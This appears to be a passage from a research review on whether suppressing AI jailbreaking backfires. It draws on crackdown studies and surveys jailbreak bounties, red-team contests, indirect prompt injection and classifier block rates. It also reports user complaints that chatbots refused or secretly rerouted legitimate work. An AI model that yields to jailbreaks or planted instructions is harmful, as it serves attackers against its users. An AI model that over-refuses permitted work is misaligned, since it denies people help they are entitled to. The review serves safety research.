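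Posts per person rose after the move because casual members had left, not because the ban made the remaining members more active. The researchers found 8,651 people in the Trump community and 286 incels who had kept the same username. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, and they typically posted less after the move, by about 43% in the Trump community and 31% among the incels.

The heaviest posters cut back the most, to about a quarter of their previous output, while the lightest posted more. Some of that would happen without a ban, because people who happen to be very active on a forum for four months will, on average, be less active in the next four.

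Among Trump supporters' posts that mentioned favorite targets such as Democrats and leftists, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 42%. It rose by about a third among people with matching usernames, so the departure of milder members can't fully explain the increase. The incels' posts showed no significant change in toxicity.

A community that becomes smaller but more toxic can produce less abuse in total. If posts fell by 55% and the toxic share of all posts rose by 42%, there would be about 36% fewer toxic posts. This calculation is rough because the researchers measured toxicity in posts about particular targets rather than in all posts. It also treats all toxic posts as equally harmful, which they may not be.

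The theory of deviancy amplification predicts that a ban will make the remaining members more extreme, and the Trump community fits that prediction. But Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest another possible explanation. Reddit's moderation no longer applied, so people may have started posting what Reddit would have removed. Jailbreakers on a private site might likewise share more dangerous methods than they did on Reddit, even if the ban hadn't changed their attitudes.

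Both communities were also unusually well prepared. r/The_Donald's moderators had created a backup site in 2019 and kept advertising it at the top of the forum. The researchers chose communities whose leaders had organized a move to a public website, so their findings don't cover communities that scatter. r/ChatGPTJailbreak, whose members reportedly got no warning, may have scattered.

### Police action against attack services

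Booters are websites that, for a few dollars a month, will flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. Customers don't need any technical skill, and some use booters to knock opponents out of online games. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues counted these attacks with honeypots, decoy machines that attackers mistake for ones that can relay their traffic. The first five rows of the table come from their study, which covers 2016 to 2019, and the last two come from Vu and colleagues.

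| Crackdown | Change in attacks worldwide | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the attack network Mirai, and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
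| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected number and then matched those periods to events. Their five rows therefore include only crackdowns that were followed by a drop in attacks. The method was also poorly suited to finding a crackdown that increased attacks worldwide.

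*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from an internet exchange and two internet providers around the December 2018 operation. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter was soon back at a new address.

HackForums' decision to close the section where booter owners advertised is the closest parallel to the closure of r/ChatGPTJailbreak, because a website closed a meeting place rather than police making arrests. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it too closed in 2018, and advertising spread across separate Discord and Telegram channels with no central site. The 13-week effect is the longest in the table, but the forum's decision may not be the only cause, because police had arrested the alleged operators of two well-known booters in the previous two months.

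The seizure of Webstresser led to a 146% rise in attacks on targets in the Netherlands for four weeks, presumably as reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. But Dutch targets normally received only 2% or 3% of the world's attacks, so the rise added perhaps 3% or 4% to the usual total, and attacks worldwide still fell by about a fifth. The Dutch figures alone would have suggested that the crackdown had backfired badly.

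Britain's National Crime Agency took a gentler approach from December 2017 to June 2018, buying Google advertisements that told people searching for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American targets continued to rise. According to Vu and colleagues, the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, and its apparent effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

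If visible prohibitions generally provoked people, the warnings should have led to more attacks. But many booter users wrongly believed their activity was legal, so they learned something new about the risk from the advertisements. A chatbot's refusal carries no such legal threat, and a user who has already met several refusals learns little from another.

In December 2022, police went further than in earlier operations. They seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Twenty-five of the 48 came back, typically within a day. Their new sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, but the number of attacks worldwide recovered within about six weeks. Customers had apparently found other services or other ways to attack, so counting only visits to the reopened sites would overstate the operation's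 lasting effect.

All 11 booters that police seized in May 2023 returned, and attacks didn't clearly fall. Nine had been through the first operation, and their owners set up new addresses faster this time. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may remove only the less committed operators. They also found signs of deterrence, such as more talk on HackForums about the risk of arrest than five years earlier. Some of the researchers had helped police prepare the operation, so hostility toward it is unlikely to explain their modest verdict.

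### Drug markets and software pirates

Police action disrupted online drug markets for about as long. In November 2014, an international police operation called Onymous closed several hidden drug markets, including Silk Road 2, Hydra and Cloud-Nine, but not two large rivals, Agora and Evolution. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) estimated weekly sales on all five from the number of customer reviews.

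After the police operation, sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that the police had left alone, and then rose well above their old level. Prices hardly changed. Sales had already been growing before the operation, so the later rise is not clear evidence that it backfired. The data came from incomplete copies of the websites, so the researchers compared trends by eye and did not model what would have happened without the operation.

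Twelve weeks after the operation, 81% of the dealers who had sold only on Agora or Evolution were still there, but only 8% of those who had sold only on the closed markets could be found on either site. Most of the missing dealers may have quit, or they may have changed their names, which would have made it harder for police to connect them to their earlier sales.

*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* covers 39 such markets from 2013 to 2015 and estimates that Operation Onymous, a police crackdown, removed 627 sellers. The closure of the Evolution market a few months later caused a larger loss, 910 sellers, without police involvement. Evolution's administrators had disappeared with their customers' money.

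A decade later, the trade still attracted many people. When European police shut a market called Archetyp in June 2025, it had more than half a million active users, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *An archetypal drug market*.

Software pirates also recovered from raids. In August 2020, police in several countries raided the Scene, a network of pirate groups. TorrentFreak's *Scene Bust Triggered Historic Drop in Pirate Releases* (2020) reports that releases began to fall as soon as rumors of the raids spread, and that many groups took their servers offline as a precaution. TorrentFreak's *‘Pirate’ Releases Recover From Historic Drop Caused By Scene Busts* (2021) reports that output had roughly returned to normal five months later.

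Earlier raids may have had even less effect. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni cite a 2014 time-series study of several large international operations against pirates, which found no significant change in the number of active groups or the number of files they released. These results suggest that the Scene could keep its customs when it lost members and that someone else was usually willing to take over, but not that raids made it bigger.

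### China blocks Instagram

China's government abruptly blocked Instagram in September 2014, during pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong. Many people in China had been using the app every day, and they could regain access with a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes a connection through another country.

Many did so at once. By September 30, two days after the block, four of the 50 most popular free apps in Apple's Chinese store were VPNs, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*. At one point, users of a single forum were posting several new VPN tutorials a minute.

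*How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) used records of millions of people's actions on social media to study the effects of China's block of Instagram. The block caused a sudden increase in the number of people in China using Twitter and Facebook, which the government had blocked years earlier. Users had downloaded VPNs to get back to their photographs, and the VPNs also gave them access to other blocked sites. An article from the Open Technology Fund points out that these users could have used a VPN before the block but downloaded one only when they lost something they were used to.

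This is a partial backfire, because more people reached Twitter but those who didn't use a VPN lost Instagram. An app's ranking also doesn't show how many people downloaded it or what proportion of Instagram's users gave up.

Chen and Yang's *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) reports an experiment with a very different result. The researchers gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone hardly changed what the students read, since nearly half never used it and those who did rarely visited blocked foreign news sites. The researchers also temporarily encouraged some students to read foreign news, and those students began visiting the sites and kept doing so after the encouragement ended.

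The two studies are consistent if people care mainly about losing what they already have. Instagram's users had lost something familiar, while most of the students had grown up without the foreign news sites and didn't miss them. Reactance theory predicts this difference, but habit explains it just as well. Someone who wants to see friends' photographs will install a VPN whether or not the censorship makes them angry.

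Circumvention can also rise without a new restriction. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that people evaded censorship more during the early pandemic, when they were following the news closely. If a government had happened to block a popular website then, an observer might have attributed the whole increase to the block.

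### A disc key and a games console

The episode most like the spread of a jailbreak began in early 2007, when hackers published a key, a short string of numbers and letters, that could help people copy encrypted HD DVDs, a type of high-definition video disc. The body that licensed the encryption sent legal demands to websites that displayed the key. On May 1, users of the news-sharing site Digg discovered that the site was deleting posts containing the key, and they posted it repeatedly until Digg stopped deleting it. People also put the key on T-shirts and in songs.

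The usual measure of this backfire is the number of Google results for the key. Press reports at the time put it at under 10,000 before the revolt and several hundred thousand within days. The key spread widely, but film copying did not necessarily increase, since most of the people who posted the key probably had no use for it and only wanted to defy the demand.

The second case began in 2010, when a Sony update removed the option to install the Linux operating system on PlayStation 3 consoles people already owned. In January 2011, Sony sued George Hotz and other hackers who had published ways to jailbreak the console. In early April, Anonymous attacked Sony's websites in retaliation. Later that month, intruders stole data from about 77 million PlayStation Network accounts, and Sony took the network offline for more than three weeks.

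The 77 million figure counts victims of the theft, so it doesn't measure how many people the lawsuit provoked. A handful of intruders could have carried out the theft, and nobody has established that the lawsuit motivated them. Anonymous denied responsibility. Comparing the number of people who jailbroke their consoles before and after the suit would better test whether it encouraged jailbreaking, but nobody seems to have counted them. Hotz settled with Sony and agreed not to attack its products again.

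### Why famous backfires mislead

In 2003, the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer over an aerial picture of her house in Malibu, one of thousands he had taken to record erosion along the California coast. Before the lawsuit, the picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. More than 400,000 people visited the site over the next month. The writer Mike Masnick later named this kind of backfire the "Streisand effect".

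People remember failed attempts at suppression because the failure makes them famous. If a website takes down a picture and no one objects, there is nothing to report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies send 10,000 takedown demands and 20 backfire. Newspapers might cover all 20 and almost none of the rest. A reader who knew only those stories would think that suppression nearly always backfires, although it did so in one case out of 500.

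Successful takedowns are easy to overlook. The Church of Scientology succeeded in some early removals of the Tom Cruise video, and when one effort had pirated copies of e-books taken down, sales of those titles rose by 11%.

The opposite bias is also possible. Police forces and companies publicize crackdowns soon after they happen, when the effect is largest, and have little reason to report it when activity recovers. Anyone who relied on their announcements would think that suppression nearly always works. The studies of booters are more reliable than either kind of story because they count attacks every week, whether or not anything newsworthy has happened.

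### Suppressing text that soon stops working

A jailbreak, like the disc key, is easy to copy, so a prompt removed from Reddit still works for anyone who has saved it. Booters, however, need servers that police can seize, and drug dealers need to post parcels that police can intercept.

But a jailbreak usually goes out of date faster than the disc key did. The key still opened existing discs after the licensing body replaced it for new ones. A chatbot runs on the company's own computers, so a successful patch stops a jailbreak for everyone at once. Users then need a new one, and a forum is useful mainly for finding out which jailbreaks currently work. Closing the forum should hurt casual users most, just as the closures on Reddit deterred newcomers. The people who write jailbreaks can stay in touch through private chats. This doesn't apply to open-weight models, which companies can't patch.

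Jailbreakers may also be harder to discourage than booter operators. In slides about their research, Collier and colleagues describe managing a booter's servers as tedious, low-status work, which helps explain why operators quit when the work becomes risky. People who jailbreak for fun or admiration get their reward from the work itself, and most of them face no risk of arrest.

The Instagram case suggests how a new limit on an existing chatbot could weaken its older limits. Users looking for a way to recover what they lost might find a universal jailbreak, which could also unlock things they had never thought to request, as a VPN did for Instagram's users. A narrow jailbreak would not have that effect.

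Most of the drops measured in the studies of booters and drug markets lasted between three and 13 weeks, so researchers would probably need to follow a jailbreaking community for longer than that to detect a recovery. A survey of jailbreaking forums in January 2026, a month after Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, might have found a sharp fall and missed a recovery in the spring.

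## Bounties, contests and gentler refusals

AI companies also invite people to jailbreak their models and pay some of those who succeed. An invitation removes the prohibition but not the challenge, so how people respond helps show which of the two attracts jailbreakers. Gentler refusals keep the restriction but make it less confrontational.

### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. It first tested them in private with HackerOne, a company that runs reward programs for finding security flaws. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405, including some newcomers, and 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single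 method that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this over two months, and nobody got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a model protected by classifiers for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart gives 339 as the number who passed the first level, so the total may leave out people who didn't. Four participants cleared all eight levels, all in the last two days, one with a universal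 jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

The challenge opened without a prize. Two days later, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to clear every level and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic published only totals for the week, not the daily figures that might have shown whether the money attracted more people.

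The prize money came to about $15 for each hour participants spent, and all of it went to the four winners. Most participants were therefore unpaid, and may have taken part for fun, for credit or in the hope of winning. In HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, an employee attributes the community's approach to curiosity and creativity, though HackerOne has a commercial interest in describing the community favorably.

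Anthropic had asked these people to attack, so they weren't defying it. A safeguard that is hard to break can evidently attract hundreds of people even when they have no prohibition to resent. The challenge doesn't show whether the same people would have attacked the model uninvited, or how many defiant jailbreakers stayed away because Anthropic was running it.

### How much the classifiers block

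The best-known figure for the classifiers comes from an automated test, not either contest. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without classifiers, 86% succeeded; with them, 4.4% did. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, but this increase was not statistically significant.

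Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several newer designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The older system used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, so an answer in code words could seem harmless when checked without the question. An "exchange" classifier checks both together. The final version starts with a low-compute check of the model's internal activity and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second classifier.

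The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
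| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery in 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 discoveries on average, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak.

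Bounties can also miss weaknesses, so an unclaimed prize is limited evidence that a safeguard is secure. Nobody in the program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The final version refused about one query in 2,000. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Compared with the previous-generation system in the table, the drop was about a third. By either comparison, the stronger safeguard refused less, so making a model harder to jailbreak need not annoy more users. But these classifiers cover a narrow set of weapons topics, unlike the broader ones on Fable 5 that drew complaints.

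### Prizes at OpenAI and Gray Swan

OpenAI runs its jailbreak bounties in private. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that would get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions. Participants had to apply and keep all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential. A year later, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and raised the reward to $50,000. This is less than a third of the company's top reward for security flaws, which is $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026).

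Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests on a website called the Arena. In spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Unlike a simple chatbot, an agent can take actions such as making purchases. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and the prizes totaled $171,800.

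A later contest focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or web page. This differs from ordinary jailbreaking because the agent's user may be the victim. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants competed for a $40,000 prize pool and produced 8,648 successful attacks.

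Both prize pools come to about $86 per participant, which is consistent with prize money determining turnout. Two contests are too few to establish this, and the second was also shorter and required participants to conceal their attacks. In October 2026, Gray Swan started a contest with $300,000 in prizes, which would attract about 3,500 people at the same ratio. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that such contests now recur throughout the year, so Gray Swan could compare turnout across many prize pools.

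### Diversion or training?

Contests might divert people from sharing jailbreaks in public, or they might train more people to write them. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

The argument for diversion is strongest if a few people produce most of the jailbreaks. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results, and in the 2023 forum data, 28 persistent accounts posted about 18% of the jailbreaks. Hiring a few such people could noticeably reduce the supply of new prompts. In May 2025, Anthropic invited participants from its earlier bounty to return for another program, so some may have developed a lasting relationship with the company. But one person who stays on a forum can still post a jailbreak that thousands copy.

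The argument that contests train attackers is easier to document. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Arena now has beginners' challenges, certificates and a route to paid work for clients for its best performers. Its original top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that an undergraduate from a nontechnical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. Contests can also make successful attackers better known. Anthropic published the names of its winners and a general description of the strategies that worked.

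Even so, Gray Swan has had trouble keeping people interested. The Arena's community grew to about 15,000 people, measured by Discord participation, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking without a lot of work by the company. He also said fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the best models, because the tests require more technical skill. This supports the idea that stronger safeguards drive away casual jailbreakers, but the move from chatbots to more complicated agents could have the same effect.

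Researchers could measure diversion by comparing how often the 405 people Anthropic invited to its private bounty and the 395 it turned away posted jailbreaks publicly before and after the program. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose people partly for their experience and ethical judgment. In a future bounty with too many qualified applicants, the company could choose among them by lottery. If the winners then posted fewer jailbreaks publicly than the losers, the bounty would probably be the reason.

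Researchers would have to keep watching after the program ended, because someone who spends a week on a contest has less time for forums that week but may return with better skills.

### Disputes over submitted prompts

Secrecy may keep out the people a company most wants to divert. Latent Space reports that Pliny sat out Anthropic's $30,000 prize in February 2025 partly because the data would not be open. Pliny also complained about bugs, faulty judging and changing rules. Anthropic did find that its automated grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions. But it calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for only 0.26%, and said most affected users had tried again.

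BT6, the hacker group that Pliny helps lead, refuses work if it can't release the data. Its members object to a company collecting the community's prompts without letting other people study them. The dispute is mainly about who controls the prompts and who can access them, regardless of who legally owns them.

Gray Swan restricts access to most of its contest data. After the prompt-injection contest, it gave each AI company the attacks on that company's models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to British and American government institutes. It publicly released 95 successful attacks, about 1% of the total, all against the open-weight model Qwen. None of these worked on the closed models. After the earlier contest on agents, Gray Swan planned to keep its collection of attacks on a private leaderboard, to prevent misuse and to stop developers from tuning models to pass known tests.

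These are good reasons to withhold working attacks, but a confidential bounty requires hobbyists to accept money in place of the credit they could earn by publishing their methods. Those who accept may already have been willing to keep quiet, in which case the bounty does little to reduce public sharing.

Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the AI evaluation group Transluce gives developers advance notice of the most serious flaws its own research finds, including universal jailbreaks, but remains free to publish. A bounty with a similar compromise might attract people who refuse permanent secrecy, but it would also leave developers less time to fix a jailbreak before others could copy it.

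### The safest useful answer

In 2025, OpenAI began replacing flat refusals with the most helpful answer its models could safely give. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains how the company trained GPT-5 to do this. Earlier training focused on whether a request looked acceptable, while the new method assesses the answer, penalizing unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewarding help, including indirect help such as a safer alternative. For example, someone who asks about mixing two cleaning products might learn why the fumes are dangerous and what to do after breathing them, but not how to produce more.

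OpenAI found that GPT-5 was more helpful than its earlier model o3 and gave safer answers to requests that could have good or bad purposes. GPT-5's remaining failures were also less severe. The preference for partial answers agrees with the laboratory results on refusal wording, but neither finding shows whether people make fewer jailbreak attempts.

Complaints about censorship were almost as common on r/ChatGPT in November 2025, a few months after GPT-5's release, as in early 2023, so gentler answers had not made them disappear. This is weak evidence, because other changes to ChatGPT were also upsetting users that autumn, and people who are satisfied with an answer rarely post about it.

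Partial answers might still discourage people who jailbreak for fun, because they have to work out whether anything important is missing before they can tell if they have succeeded. Someone who needs the dangerous details has the same difficulty but a stronger reason to keep going.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) instead proposes that the model still refuse, but explain why and suggest constructive alternatives. A company could test this against OpenAI's method, withholding the same information in both, and count how many users reworded their requests or tried a jailbreak. A third group could receive a flat refusal. Comparing the three groups would help separate the effect of a kinder explanation from that of a less noticeable limit.

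### Weaker models and verified access

According to Anthropic's support page, Fable 5 by default switches flagged requests to a less capable model automatically, and the conversation continues. Blocked requests about biology, chemistry and other life sciences go to Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity techniques go to Opus 4.8.

Switching to a weaker model inconveniences users less than a refusal if the weaker model can do the job. But Fable 5's safeguards also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text that the user never typed can trigger the switch, and rewording the request may not help. The weaker model can also refuse. The engineer who writes techtipsy complained that the older model got in the way of security work too.

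Companies can instead relax the limits for people they have checked. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic was setting up a program to give approved biology researchers access to Mythos 5, according to Silicon Canals. Anthropic also offers security professionals exemptions through a Cyber Verification Program.

techtipsy describes several costs of applying to that program beyond the wait and the identity check. Applicants lose any exemption from Anthropic's usual storage of their data, which worried the engineer because the work could involve confidential code. Anthropic may also turn them down after all that. The engineer pointed out that criminals don't need to apply, since they can use open-weight models.

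That leaves honest users with most of the inconvenience, though verification still has some use because the best closed models may be able to do things that open-weight ones can't. Verification could reduce resentment among professionals who get approval quickly, but rejecting someone who has already handed over a passport might increase it. It also offers little to jailbreakers who, like Pliny, want to stay pseudonymous.

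Anthropic could learn more by comparing approved users with similar applicants still waiting for a decision. If the approved users made fewer jailbreak attempts, access probably helped. A fair comparison would exclude attempts to get anything that approval now permits, since approved users would stop making those even if their attitudes hadn't changed.

### Limits that users discover for themselves

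Hiding a restriction to avoid provoking users may make them angrier when they find it. In September 2025, users discovered that ChatGPT was moving some emotional or sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a stricter model without telling them. Many had chosen GPT-4o for its personality, and they protested that OpenAI had overridden their choice. Because the switches were secret and also took away a model they valued, it's unclear from the protests how people would have reacted if OpenAI had announced each switch.

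Anthropic's hidden limit on using Fable 5 for AI research helps separate the two complaints. After the outcry, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users would see when such requests went to Opus 4.8, and that developers who connected their own software to the model would receive a reason for the block. It also apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", according to Willison.

Willison welcomed the disclosure but thought Anthropic should drop this category of restrictions. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, had objected to the limit itself, arguing that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research while letting everyone else do so. Making the limit visible therefore addressed the objection to secrecy but didn't satisfy people who wanted the restriction removed.

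Anthropic's support page still lists some AI research tasks among those that Fable 5 blocks. But comparing jailbreak attempts before and after the disclosure would be difficult, because the limit was hidden for only a short time and users knew about it for most of that time. Anthropic also changed how it handled blocked requests, replacing weakened answers with answers from another model.

### How much companies should disclose

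Users can't appeal a limit they don't know about. People who successfully appealed Anthropic's account bans at least knew they had lost access. Published rules also let outsiders check whether a company blocks only dangerous uses or also blocks work that threatens its business.

Disclosure also makes a model more predictable. A programmer who gets a poor answer needs to know whether to fix the program, reword the request or use another model. Researchers who test a secretly weakened model could mistake the restriction for a lack of ability.

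The main argument for saying less is that attackers learn from feedback. Anthropic acknowledged that its public challenge was easier than a real attack because the grader told participants whether an answer contained enough harmful detail. A criminal would normally have to follow the instructions to find out if they worked. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could update them during a real attack.

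But a company can tell users that it has blocked a request without telling them how close they came to succeeding. It can publish the categories it restricts and keep the exact settings secret. Anthropic does roughly this with Fable 5, listing what its cybersecurity classifiers should block and inviting researchers to report jailbreaks through HackerOne.

Partial answers make the choice harder. A chatbot that specifies what it has left out may help an attacker decide what to ask next, but if it doesn't mention the omission, an innocent user may think the answer is complete. A general notice that some details are missing would avoid the worst of both problems, although it would prompt some users to look for them.

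A company could test this by giving users notices with different amounts of detail and tracking what they do next. Giving some users no notice would make the comparison clearer, but it would also repeat the secrecy that people protested against.
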